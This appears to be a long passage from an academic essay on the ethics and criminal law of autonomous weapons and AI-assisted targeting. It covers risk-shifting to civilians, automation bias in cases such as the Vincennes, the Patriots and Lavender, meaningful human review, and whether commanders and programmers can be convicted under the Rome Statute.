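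This result holds only if the tolerance level is morally right, not just legal. If a regulator sets it too low and the engineers have no reason to know, Simpson and Müller would hold the public authorities responsible. One might also argue that a weapon's tolerance level should be strict, so that someone is to blame for every civilian it kills. The civilians never agreed to the risk, and the army that gains from the weapon has moved the danger from its own soldiers to them.

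### When it is fair to shift the risk

Simpson and Müller answer with a comparison they develop from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. A government can choose among these policies.

| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
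| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, and they can reasonably object. Policy G makes everyone safer, though some gain more than others. Policy H would be fairer than G if it were available.

Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon would resemble G. The attacking army's soldiers would face no risk, and civilians on the other side would face less than they would from human troops. H is not possible because the army cannot share the remaining risk equally. They therefore require that the weapon be less dangerous to those civilians than an all-human force, and that the danger be as low as is technologically feasible. They compare the weapon to a dam that protects villagers in a valley from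 floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are still better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

The conditions are sensible, but an average can hide a case of policy F. Suppose human troops would expose each of 100,000 civilians to a risk of 10 in 100,000. A weapon cuts this to 4 in 100,000 for the 95,000 townspeople but raises it to 50 in 100,000 for the 5,000 farmers, because its sensors misidentify their tools as rifles. Expected deaths fall from 10 to 6.3, but the farmers are five times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller's own principle, that precautions must be justifiable to each person at risk, implies that the army should not use this weapon near farms.

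The dam is also an imperfect comparison because the council that builds it does not cause the floods, whereas an army creates both the risk from its soldiers and the risk from its weapon. If the army would not otherwise have sent soldiers to a village, the villagers' risk without the weapon was close to zero, and the weapon makes them worse off. Simpson and Müller accept that the weapons might make war too easy to start, and they present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for using the weapons to be right overall.

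Their demand for the lowest feasible risk doesn't determine the decision threshold either. Designers can nearly always reduce the danger to civilians by raising the threshold, until the weapon never fires. Where they stop depends on how much military advantage they will give up to spare a civilian. This is the ratio of *H* to *B* again, so the authorities who approve the weapon should know that ratio and be able to defend it.

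### The policy, the foreseeable failures and the single death

Designers are responsible for the parts of a weapon's policy that they specified, such as its classes, labels, objective and threshold. They did not choose everything the network learned from the data, but they decided to release it and have to justify how much they checked first. They are also responsible for failures they could have foreseen, unless they gave a clear warning and the army ignored it.

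Responsibility for one particular person's death is harder to assign. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove in a formal model that some reasonable-sounding demands conflict once machines are autonomous enough and interact with people in loops. Two of the demands are that nobody bears more responsibility than they could foresee and that responsibility for every kind of outcome is fully shared out. If one of these two has to go, it should be the second, at least where responsibility means blame, because dropping the first would allow people to be blamed for what they could not have foreseen.

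If the drone killed the drilling crew in a region its designers had excluded, the commander who sent it there is to blame. If the designers had approved it for that region without testing it on trucks that carry pipes, the designers are largely at fault. If they had tested it properly and its error rate was within a justified limit, nobody may be to blame, although the people who accepted that error rate still owe the families an explanation.

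As with the malaria drug, investigators cannot tell from the deaths alone which of these happened. They will need the drone's images and scores, the labelling instructions, the test results and a count of the drone's other mistakes. Designers can make sure in advance that these records exist. Those who fail to do so are at fault for that, even if they are not to blame for the deaths.

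## Whether human approval makes a machine's target choice trustworthy

Suppose the drone that fired on the drilling crew had needed an officer's approval for each target. Her screen shows a truck with a box around it, a label marking it as armed, and a button to approve the strike. The drone would no longer be an autonomous weapon, because a person would formally make each decision to attack, and investigators would have one more person to question. But the crew would have lived only if something on the screen, or something the officer knew about the district, had made her doubt the label.

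### Errors that belong to a team

Bo thinks people and machines usually work together in armies, so comparing humans with machines misses most of what armies do. Britain's defence ministry calls teams of people and machines its "default approach" to artificial intelligence. People shape the software, which then shapes their choices by determining which targets they see. Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect this to lead to "minotaur" warfare, in which artificial intelligence directs groups of people.

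Mistakes in a team are often connected. Bo cites the idea of a forced error, where a person makes the final mistake but earlier faults in the system made it inevitable. Suppose the software's summary leaves out a report that the truck belongs to a drilling company, and the officer relies on the summary when she approves the strike. She makes an error, but there is little point in asking whether it was really hers or the machine's.

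This is a good reason to change what a trial measures, but not to stop comparing people with machines. Evaluators could put soldiers, software and teams of both through the same scenarios and count the wrongful attacks each would make. A team might do worse than either the soldiers or the software alone. Investigators can also often establish what the people and the machines each contributed, as they did after the Kunduz attack.

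Heller accepts that human-machine teams need study, but adds that some states, especially weaker ones, will use autonomous weapons just to replace soldiers. He also objects to Bo's worry that software hampers the people who use it. If it helps them identify targets more accurately, he says, "enable" would be the better word. He argues that automation bias does harm only when the machine's recommendation is wrong. When the recommendation is right, the danger is undertrust, in which people disregard a machine they have no reason to doubt. This is why he thinks people belong in the loop only where the machine cannot be trusted.

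To apply this rule, an army must know beforehand where the machine will fail, and a detector that works very well in the desert may work poorly in snow. The rule also overlooks how unequal the two mistakes are when the officer's only power is to refuse. An officer who trusts the machine too little lets a lawful target escape, which does much less immediate harm than killing a civilian by trusting it too much. The escape can still lead to deaths later, for instance if the army shells the area instead.

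### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports the Navy inquiry's finding that the crew misread data from the ship's Aegis defence system. They concluded that the airliner was descending at the speed of a fighter, when it was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

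*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, stating that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew refused to believe it. The newspaper's account supports only the narrower claim that the crew misread data on speed and altitude. Either way, a more accurate radar would not have saved the passengers.

The captain's standard of proof also mattered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer, said the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane had not come to join the fight. If a crew requires proof that a plane is harmless, rather than proof that it is hostile, it could kill civilians even when it reads its instruments correctly, because much of what a radar shows is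 ambiguous.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence units made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operator who shot down the Navy jet on 2 April acted on a false classification. About ten days earlier, another Patriot unit had shot down a British Tornado, killing both its crew, after the system misclassified it as a missile that homes in on radars. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes both accidents as cascades of human and machine failure. An automated aid made the first error, and the units' practice of defaulting to automatic settings made that error more likely to become fatal.

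*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) attributes the contrast to how each service ran its system. The Army's training and procedures favoured the machine's judgement, while the Navy's favoured the human's. People died under both approaches, so neither is safe in itself.

The study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin classifies the possible outcomes when a person reviews a machine's advice. The Vincennes case fits its category only loosely, because the crew seem to have misread the data rather than knowingly rejected it.

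| | The person follows the machine | The person goes against the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion (the Vincennes, the Kunduz gunship) |
| **The machine is wrong** | Automation bias (the Patriots) | Correct rejection |

Approval makes the attacks more accurate only if the reviewer rejects wrong proposals more often than right ones. Let *e* be the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals she rejects, and *r* the share of right proposals she rejects. The share of approved attacks that are wrong is then

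*e*(1 − *c*) / (*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)).

Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. If a reviewer rejects half of the wrong targets and a tenth of the right ones, she approves 50 wrong targets and 810 right ones, and the error rate falls from 10 to about 5.8 per cent. If she rejects a tenth of both, she spares ten wrongly listed people, but the error rate stays at 10 per cent. In that case, her review has not improved on the machine's sorting of civilians from combatants.

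### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up a correct judgement when a machine disagrees. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, they answered again, and they chose whether to fire a missile.

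The researchers tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Their first answers had been right in 72.1 per cent of rounds in the laboratory and 65.0 per cent online. In the rounds where the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8 and 41.3 per cent of the time. The robot's appearance made little difference, since people changed their answers in 65.1 per cent of cases when a plain machine disagreed with them through a text box.

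The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. Participants also had some reason to give way to the machine, because they could not see the symbol again, they were unsure of their memory, and nobody had told them that the advice was random. The experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when a reviewer has no way to check the machine.

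Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with ten seconds or less to look. Participants then received advice, some of it wrong, from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After advice from the algorithm, people who knew least about artificial intelligence switched about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background in it and 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching can be sensible, so these figures measure reliance, not error. They suggest that a little knowledge of artificial intelligence may make people trust an algorithm more without making them more careful.

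Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

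The study also offers doubtful evidence of a great deal of undertrust. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but it counts anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice. The cadets should have had about 520 easy rounds with advice from the algorithm, and the analysis includes 516, so it seems to include many rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and had nothing to change.

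The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but training may not be the cause. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and were already better at recognising the aircraft, though the model adjusts for that difference in skill. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. The participants were also not tired, frightened or dozens of targets into a shift.

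Consistently accurate machines can also make people worse reviewers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to study the next one. Heller could argue that such a reviewer adds so little that she should be removed.

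Research outside war gives his rule some support. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people check facts online with the help of AI. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were too sure of their own judgement, and made less effort when it was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. For weapons, this would work only if the AI's confidence were a reliable guide to its accuracy. The Air Force's target recogniser was very confident while it was mostly wrong, so this policy would have let its worst mistakes through without human review.

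### What is known about Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried approval concern Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported them in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

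The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one of these officers, who said he used the time mainly to check that the target was male. It is not an average, and nobody has published the times other officers took. If the account is accurate, the check could catch only one kind of error. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people on the list are there by mistake, and five of those 100 are women. Confirming each target's sex would remove the five women and leave the 95 men.

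The reported error rate of about 10 per cent comes from a check by intelligence staff, according to a passage of Abraham's investigation that iSideWith reproduces. They examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their links to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then authorised Lavender's general use, about two weeks into the war. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of sampling error would be roughly three percentage points either way. More importantly, the check measured links to Hamas, and some people with such links are legally protected civilians. The share of people on the list who were not lawful targets could therefore have been higher than 10 per cent.

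The Israeli military disputes much of this. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said the database is not a list of people its forces may attack, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, it said its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate.

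These accounts conflict over what the software does, but both may be true about review, because an army can require an independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, relying on the Post's investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results instead to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. That would not be reassuring, but it would shift responsibility from hurried analysts to the people who set the rules.

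Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers: Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) concludes that four of the military's digital tools, including Lavender, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI, however, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims without access to the military's systems. It is reasonable to accept that Lavender existed, brought together information about suspected militants, and was used by analysts. But how long analysts usually spent on a target and how often they were wrong remain unproven.

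For American forces, the available figures mostly concern speed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that a team of 20 using the Maven system matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people. They also cite a Bloomberg report that, in the 2026 war with Iran, Maven gave commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. Neither figure measures how often the people approving strikes rejected a proposal. Early findings attribute the strike on the school in Minab to outdated coordinates, which does not establish that Maven or any other artificial intelligence chose the target. A person approving a target quickly would miss an outdated coordinate whether it came from software or from a clerk.

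### What makes approval more than a formality

A reviewer needs time, but time helps little without information to check the machine's choice against. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked and still deferred to a robot whose answers were random. An army that raised its review time from 20 seconds to five minutes might gain very little if the officer still saw only the same picture and label.

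The officer also needs information that could be right when the machine is wrong. For the drilling crew, this might be a list of companies working in the district, a call to someone on the ground, or video of the men unloading pipes. The Patriot operator had such information in the early-warning aircraft's report, but did not check it. An army could make this kind of failure less likely by requiring the officer to record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. A disagreement should then delay the attack until someone finds more evidence. People in the experiments also recorded a judgement first, but the researchers then simply invited them to change it.

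Training should cover the particular system and how it fails. A short general introduction to artificial intelligence is risky because it might produce the kind of moderately informed people who relied on the algorithm most in Horowitz and Kahn's results. An officer in the drilling district would learn more from 50 pictures of pipes that the software had mistaken for guns than from such an introduction.

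Finally, the officer must be able to refuse. Abraham's sources said that officers were in effect told to treat Lavender's verdict as an order. An officer in that position approves the target without deciding anything. The same is true if she can refuse in theory but has to justify every refusal to a superior who wants more targets, and never has to justify an approval. Since refusing usually does less immediate harm to civilians than approving, an army that wants a real check should make refusal the easier choice.

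Armies can measure whether these conditions have worked. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray queue to see whether staff notice them. An army could likewise add known civilians to a list of proposed targets, with a safeguard to prevent any attack on them, and count how many the reviewers reject, which would give a figure for *c*. If reviewers rejected only five of 100 planted civilians, the army could no longer cite their approval as evidence that its targets were lawful.

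### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, named the "moral crumple zone" after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled protects the system's reputation in the same way. Bo quotes her finding that in aviation, responsibility stayed focused on pilots while automated systems took over more of the control. Bo fears that courts will treat operators of targeting systems the same way.

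The officer who pressed the button to approve the strike could easily be blamed for a choice she barely controlled. She was the last person to act and her name is in the log, while the people who wrote the labelling instructions may have done so years earlier on another continent. If the army gave her 20 seconds, no separate evidence and an order to accept the software's choice of target, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed that procedure. The army may have required her approval partly so that it could say a human had decided.

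However, a person is not a scapegoat just because they were close to the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver had been watching a film and ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. Regulators later examined many Autopilot crashes and found both foreseeable misuse by drivers and a design that did too little to keep them engaged. Drivers and designers can both be at fault. Similarly, even if the software was bad, an officer who can plainly see pipes on the truck and approves the strike anyway has a poor excuse.

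The Vincennes case shows that the people nearest the machine do not always take the blame. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the inquiry had faulted the operators and not Aegis. But the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew, and a covering memorandum to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) withdrew an administrative censure. The crew had far more control than Elish's pilots, since they read the data and their captain gave the order to fire.

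A long chain of approvals can also make it hard to tell who is to blame. Bo draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how an analyst can feel that a commander pressed for a low estimate of casualties, while the commander believes that the analyst's information was good. Software gives each of them something else to blame. An army can guard against this by recording what each person saw, how long they had and whether they could have refused. Those records would help distinguish an officer who ignored a clear warning from one who never had a chance to see it, and what the officer knew will also matter if a prosecutor considers criminal charges.

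## Whether criminal law can reach commanders and programmers

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove every element of the offence, including the state of mind it requires, known as the mental element. A person can be plainly at fault for a death and still fall outside the definition. Suppose an autonomous weapon built to destroy military convoys finds a line of cars on its way to a wedding, attacks it and kills 30 guests. Two people seem to be at fault:

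- **The colonel** sent the weapon to patrol the road for a month. She had read the test report, which recorded that in dusty weather the weapon wrongly attacked 3 of 100 civilian convoys. The testers advised against using it where civilians travel in groups. She thought they were being overcautious and ignored the warning.
- **The programmer** had found the cause two years earlier, before the war began. In dust, the software stopped checking what the vehicles looked like and went by the spacing between them. He could have repaired this in a week, but he had a deadline, so he logged the fault as minor and left it in.

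Neither of them wanted a civilian to die, and this makes both of them hard to convict.

### What the colonel had in mind

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under a treaty called the Rome Statute. To convict the colonel of attacking civilians, its prosecutor would have to show that she directed an attack, that its target was civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting, that she intended them to be the target, and that the attack was connected with an armed conflict. The attack need not kill or injure anyone, although the version of the offence in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions does require death or injury.

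The war and the guests' civilian status are easy to prove, but it is less clear that the colonel directed the attack. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who doubts that an attack caused by a weapon's failure counts as the act of the person using it. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, treats the weapon as a tool, like any other means of warfare. He seems right about the attack itself, because the colonel sent the weapon out to attack convoys. But the crime is directing an attack *against civilians*, and she expected the weapon to attack soldiers.

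Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided". A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The colonel was aware only that it might occur. She saw a substantial and unjustified risk and went ahead anyway, which lawyers call recklessness. Lawyers in the civil law countries of continental Europe use a similar idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a bad result and accepts it.

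The case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader tried over an attack on the village of Bogoro, supports a strict reading of Article 30. Bo cites a 2008 decision in the case for the view that crimes of this kind require direct intent. In its 2014 judgment, the trial court excluded recklessness from Article 30, holding that the accused must know the result will follow unless something unexpected prevents it. Coco adds that the ICC has generally demanded a high degree of certainty.

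The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) went further and accepted recklessness as sufficient to convict someone of attacking civilians, in cases including the trial of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. The Red Cross commentary on the First Additional Protocol likewise covers someone who "accepts the possibility of it happening", though it excludes ordinary negligence. But Galić's troops deliberately shot at civilians, so his case is weak evidence of how judges would treat an officer who hoped no civilian would die.

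The two readings give different results only in the third of these cases.

| What the colonel had in mind | Strict reading | Wider reading |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the weapon to kill the guests | Guilty | Guilty |
| She was practically certain that it would attack civilians | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| She saw a real risk that it would, and accepted it | Not guilty | Guilty |
| She never read the warning, although she should have | Not guilty | Not guilty |

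One of Coco's scenarios is close to the third case. A general knows that a weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants, dismisses the concerns because he is under pressure to get results, and lets it operate in a city, where it destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a principal perpetrator if recklessness is enough.

Some scholars want to bring this wider rule into the Rome Statute. Ohlin (2016), in *The Combatant's Stance*, describes two ways to do it. One is to count *dolus eventualis* as a kind of intent, as civil lawyers often do, and the other is to argue that the law of war crimes has "otherwise provided" a lower standard. Bo's chapter *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) treats the question as open. The strict reading fits the text better, because "will occur" does not naturally describe a 3 per cent risk and the Statute's definition of this crime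 uses the word "intentionally". The ICC would therefore probably acquit the colonel, though a national court applying the wider rule might convict her.

### From a known risk to a certainty

A prosecutor might try to satisfy Article 30 by calculating the risk across many encounters. If the weapon was likely to meet 100 civilian convoys in dusty weather that month, and each had an independent 3 per cent chance of being attacked, the chance of at least one wrongful attack was 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A colonel who had worked this out would have known that the weapon would almost certainly attack some group of civilians, even if she could not have known which.

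Coco reports a proposal that would help here by letting courts infer intent when a user was "practically" or "virtually" certain of the unlawful result. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the colonel knew roughly how many civilian convoys used the road. The proposal could also cover too much. Any army that fires enough cruise missiles can be almost certain that one will malfunction and kill civilians, but few people would say that it intends those deaths. To distinguish the colonel from the missile crews, a court would have to decide whether the risk she took was justified, which it would do openly under a law of recklessness.

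The prosecutor could also argue that the weapon was indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could reliably direct it at military targets. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the laws of war, thinks it is a war crime to use a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants in a place where the two are mixed. In the tests, the weapon attacked 3 of 100 civilian convoys. The argument would be strong if it had attacked half, but states have not agreed on what error rate makes a weapon indiscriminate.

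The colonel's legal position would be much worse if she had been watching a live picture, seen flowers and ribbons on the cars, and left the weapon running. Coco thinks a user who has a legal duty to stop a weapon and deliberately fails to do so may be guilty of the crime by omission. The colonel could then be guilty even under the strict reading, because she would have known what was about to happen.

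Bo attributes the accountability gap to how the law defines war crimes. It mainly targets people who mean to harm civilians, whereas the typical wrongful attack by an autonomous weapon will be an accident. She expects the law to move towards punishing people for risks they knew about and for failures of supervision. Her diagnosis fits the wedding. The evidence against the colonel is about as strong as a prosecutor could hope for, including a written warning that she admits to having read, but she may have committed no crime that the ICC can punish.

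### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility, a superior's liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, looks more promising because it requires a less culpable state of mind. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" about the crimes. The colonel knew about the risk and could have kept the weapon on the ground.

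But the doctrine also requires a subordinate who commits a crime. A weapon has no intent or knowledge, so it commits no crime even if it kills the guests. Coco agrees with the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro, who argues that control over a weapon differs in kind from control over people. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, another Congolese commander, the ICC defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities. The colonel could have prevented the attack, but she has no subordinate to punish or report for it.

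The doctrine works better when a human subordinate has committed a crime. If the colonel was guilty of one, the general above her could be liable for ignoring what she was doing. If a lieutenant deliberately aimed the weapon at the wedding and the colonel covered it up, she could be liable for failing to punish him. On the strict reading of Article 30, though, the colonel would be acquitted, which would protect the general as well.

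Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to treat software as a "digital subordinate". They write mainly about decision-support systems such as Lavender, but their proposal applies easily to the wedding. A commander must train her soldiers, step in to prevent crimes, and discipline those who commit them. For software, training means building and testing it to comply with the law, and stepping in means monitoring it and being able to halt it. Discipline falls on the people responsible for the software, since nobody can usefully punish a program. The commander must also look for reasonably available information instead of trusting whatever the system recommends.

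If a court accepted this, the colonel would be in serious trouble because she had the information and did nothing with it. The proposal would apply even to a colonel who never opened the report, which would give officers a strong reason to read test reports.

The weapon still has not committed a crime for the colonel to prevent. Scharf and Bazzy accept that artificial intelligence lacks agency and intent, but they think judges can adapt the existing doctrine without a new treaty. However, the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and treating a weapon as a subordinate is an analogy. It is debatable whether that rule also covers forms of liability, but the colonel's lawyers would certainly rely on it.

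Scharf and Bazzy would also count programmers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because they shape what the system does. This stretches the idea of command too far. The programmer could influence the weapon while writing its software but could not recall it from the road. An engineer who can neither stop an attack nor punish anyone for it does not have effective control as the ICC has interpreted the term.

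They have a serious practical reason for relying on judges. States are reluctant to accept new binding rules on warfare, and reopening the existing treaties could weaken them. Even so, a conviction that depends on treating a drone as a soldier would be easy to attack on appeal. Coco mentions the less artificial possibility of treating command responsibility as a separate offence of neglecting one's duty. The colonel could then be guilty of failing to take feasible precautions, and the court would not have to treat the weapon as a criminal. Coco warns that this would also require significant legal development.

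### Ohlin's argument from Nuremberg

Ohlin looks for a precedent in the trials of Nazi criminals. In 1944, soldiers and civilians on the German island of Borkum beat the captured crew of an American bomber as guards marched them through the streets. The prisoners were killed at the town hall, at the end of the march. The prosecutor could not show who had caused which injury, so he described the accused as "cogs in the wheel of common design", each of them necessary for the murders.

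The Israeli court that tried Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, held that he had driven the whole machine rather than been a cog in it. The German lawyer Claus Roxin developed this into a general doctrine. Under this doctrine, a leader commits a crime *through* an organisation if it carries out his orders as a matter of course and its members are replaceable, so that if one refuses, another will do the work.

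Ohlin argues that a doctrine designed for machine-like organisations also fits real machines. A weapon carries out its orders automatically, and its parts are replaceable. The doctrine still applies if the weapon has some freedom in choosing targets, because Eichmann's officials also had discretion over how to do their work. The Rome Statute allows a conviction for committing a crime through another person, whether or not that person is guilty. Ohlin concludes that a court could convict a commander without first deciding whether the weapon is a moral agent, the question that troubled Sparrow.

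Coco objects that the weapon is not a person. He argues that it is literally an instrument, so the commander who uses it should count as a direct perpetrator. He admits that this makes little difference, since she would be a perpetrator either way. His version is simpler and fits the words "another person" better.

On the strict reading, the colonel is not guilty under either version. Eichmann's organisation did what he wanted, whereas the colonel's weapon did something she would have forbidden. Roxin's doctrine explains how a distant leader can commit a crime that he intends, but the colonel had no such intention.

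Ohlin recognises this and expects reckless commanders to be the usual problem. He thinks international criminal law deals with them badly, even where recklessness is enough for guilt, because the colonel would be guilty of the same offence as an officer who deliberately sent a weapon to kill wedding guests. National legal systems usually separate murder from manslaughter, and Ohlin thinks defendants are owed a similar distinction under international law. A judge could give the colonel a shorter sentence, but Ohlin argues that the name of the offence should also reflect how culpable she was, a principle known as fair labelling.

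He considers calling the reckless commander an accomplice. That fails for the same reason as command responsibility, since an accomplice must help someone else commit a crime and here there is only the weapon. He also proposes a new, lesser offence of recklessly committing an international crime. This fits the colonel almost exactly, because it would describe what she did without treating the weapon as a person, and it would not apply to a careful commander.

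Strict liability, which Coco also discusses, would apply even to careful commanders. The colonel would be guilty even if the test report had shown no problems. Ohlin considers the offence he proposes a modest change to the Rome Statute, but he doubts that the ICC's member states will readily add it. Individual countries could still adopt it for their own forces.

### Whether the programmer had enough control

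The guests would have lived if the programmer had repaired the fault or if the couple had chosen a different road, so criminal law needs a narrower test of causation. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* proposes a test under which a programmer has enough control over a harm if he could understand and foresee the risk, and if preventing it was part of his job.

This test excludes many failures. Bo would not normally hold a programmer responsible for a failure caused by training images that someone else had mislabelled, enemy jamming, or a change in enemy tactics that nobody foresaw. She would look more closely at a fault in the software's design. The wedding programmer is in a bad position on both parts of the test, because he had found the fault and it was his job to fix it.

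The programmer can reply that the colonel's decision came between his work and the deaths. The testers had found the problem and advised against using the weapon on such roads, and he could reasonably expect an officer to follow their advice. This is a fair defence if he was open about the fault, but it would be much weaker if he had hidden it from the testers, because the colonel would then have had no warning to ignore. A rule based on foreseeability therefore gives programmers a reason to report faults, even ones they have no time to repair.

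A prosecutor also has to deal with the two years between the programmer's work and the attack. The Rome Statute requires the accused person's conduct to take place "in the context of" an armed conflict and be associated with it, but there was no war when the programmer left the fault in.

Bo's first answer is that programmers may write or update a weapon's software during a war. If the wedding programmer released an update in the second month of the fighting and again left the fault alone, the prosecutor could point to something he did in wartime. Her second answer is that a programmer's control continues after he finishes the code, until its effects appear on the battlefield. This is convincing for someone who plans ahead, such as a saboteur who hides a bomb in peacetime to kill civilians once war breaks out. He should not escape liability because he acted early. It is less convincing for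 the wedding programmer, who had no particular war in mind and may have left the company before this one started.

Leaving a fault in place is also mainly a failure to act, which criminal law punishes only if the person had a legal duty to act. Coco observes that weapon manufacturers do not usually owe a duty of care to the forces that use their products or the people those products may kill. The programmer had duties to his employer, but it is doubtful that he had a legal duty to the wedding guests. A prosecutor would do better to charge him with approving the release of faulty software, because giving approval is an act.

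A conviction also requires the mental element. On the strict reading of Article 30, the programmer is not guilty, because he was even less certain than the colonel that civilians would die. On the wider reading, the result depends on why he marked the fault as minor. If he had written to a colleague that the weapon would probably fire on buses but the deadline came first, that would be good evidence of recklessness. If he honestly believed that nobody would use the weapon in dust, he was at most negligent, and negligence is not enough for a war crime. Bo points out that excluding recklessness would rule out criminal responsibility for programmers in most of the cases likely to arise.

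### Helping someone else's crime

Aiding and abetting seems better suited to people who work far from the battlefield. In the case law Coco reviews, the help must contribute substantially to the crime, but it can be given far away and long before the crime takes place. That would largely solve the problem of timing.

The required state of mind depends on the court. The ICC's statute covers someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which the programmer clearly did not do. The ICTY's rule requires only that someone help deliberately, knowing that the help assists a crime. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, rejects a comparison between developers and the suppliers of Zyklon B, the gas that the Nazis used in their death camps, because a 1999 ICTY ruling referred to acts "specifically directed" at helping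 a particular crime. The later rulings that Coco cites require only knowledge, but the comparison still fails for this programmer because he expected the army to use his software against military convoys, not to murder prisoners.

The programmer also can't be guilty of assisting the colonel unless she is guilty of a crime, however useful his software was to her. Even if she is guilty of a reckless attack, the prosecutor would have to show that he knew she, or someone like her, would use the weapon despite the warning.

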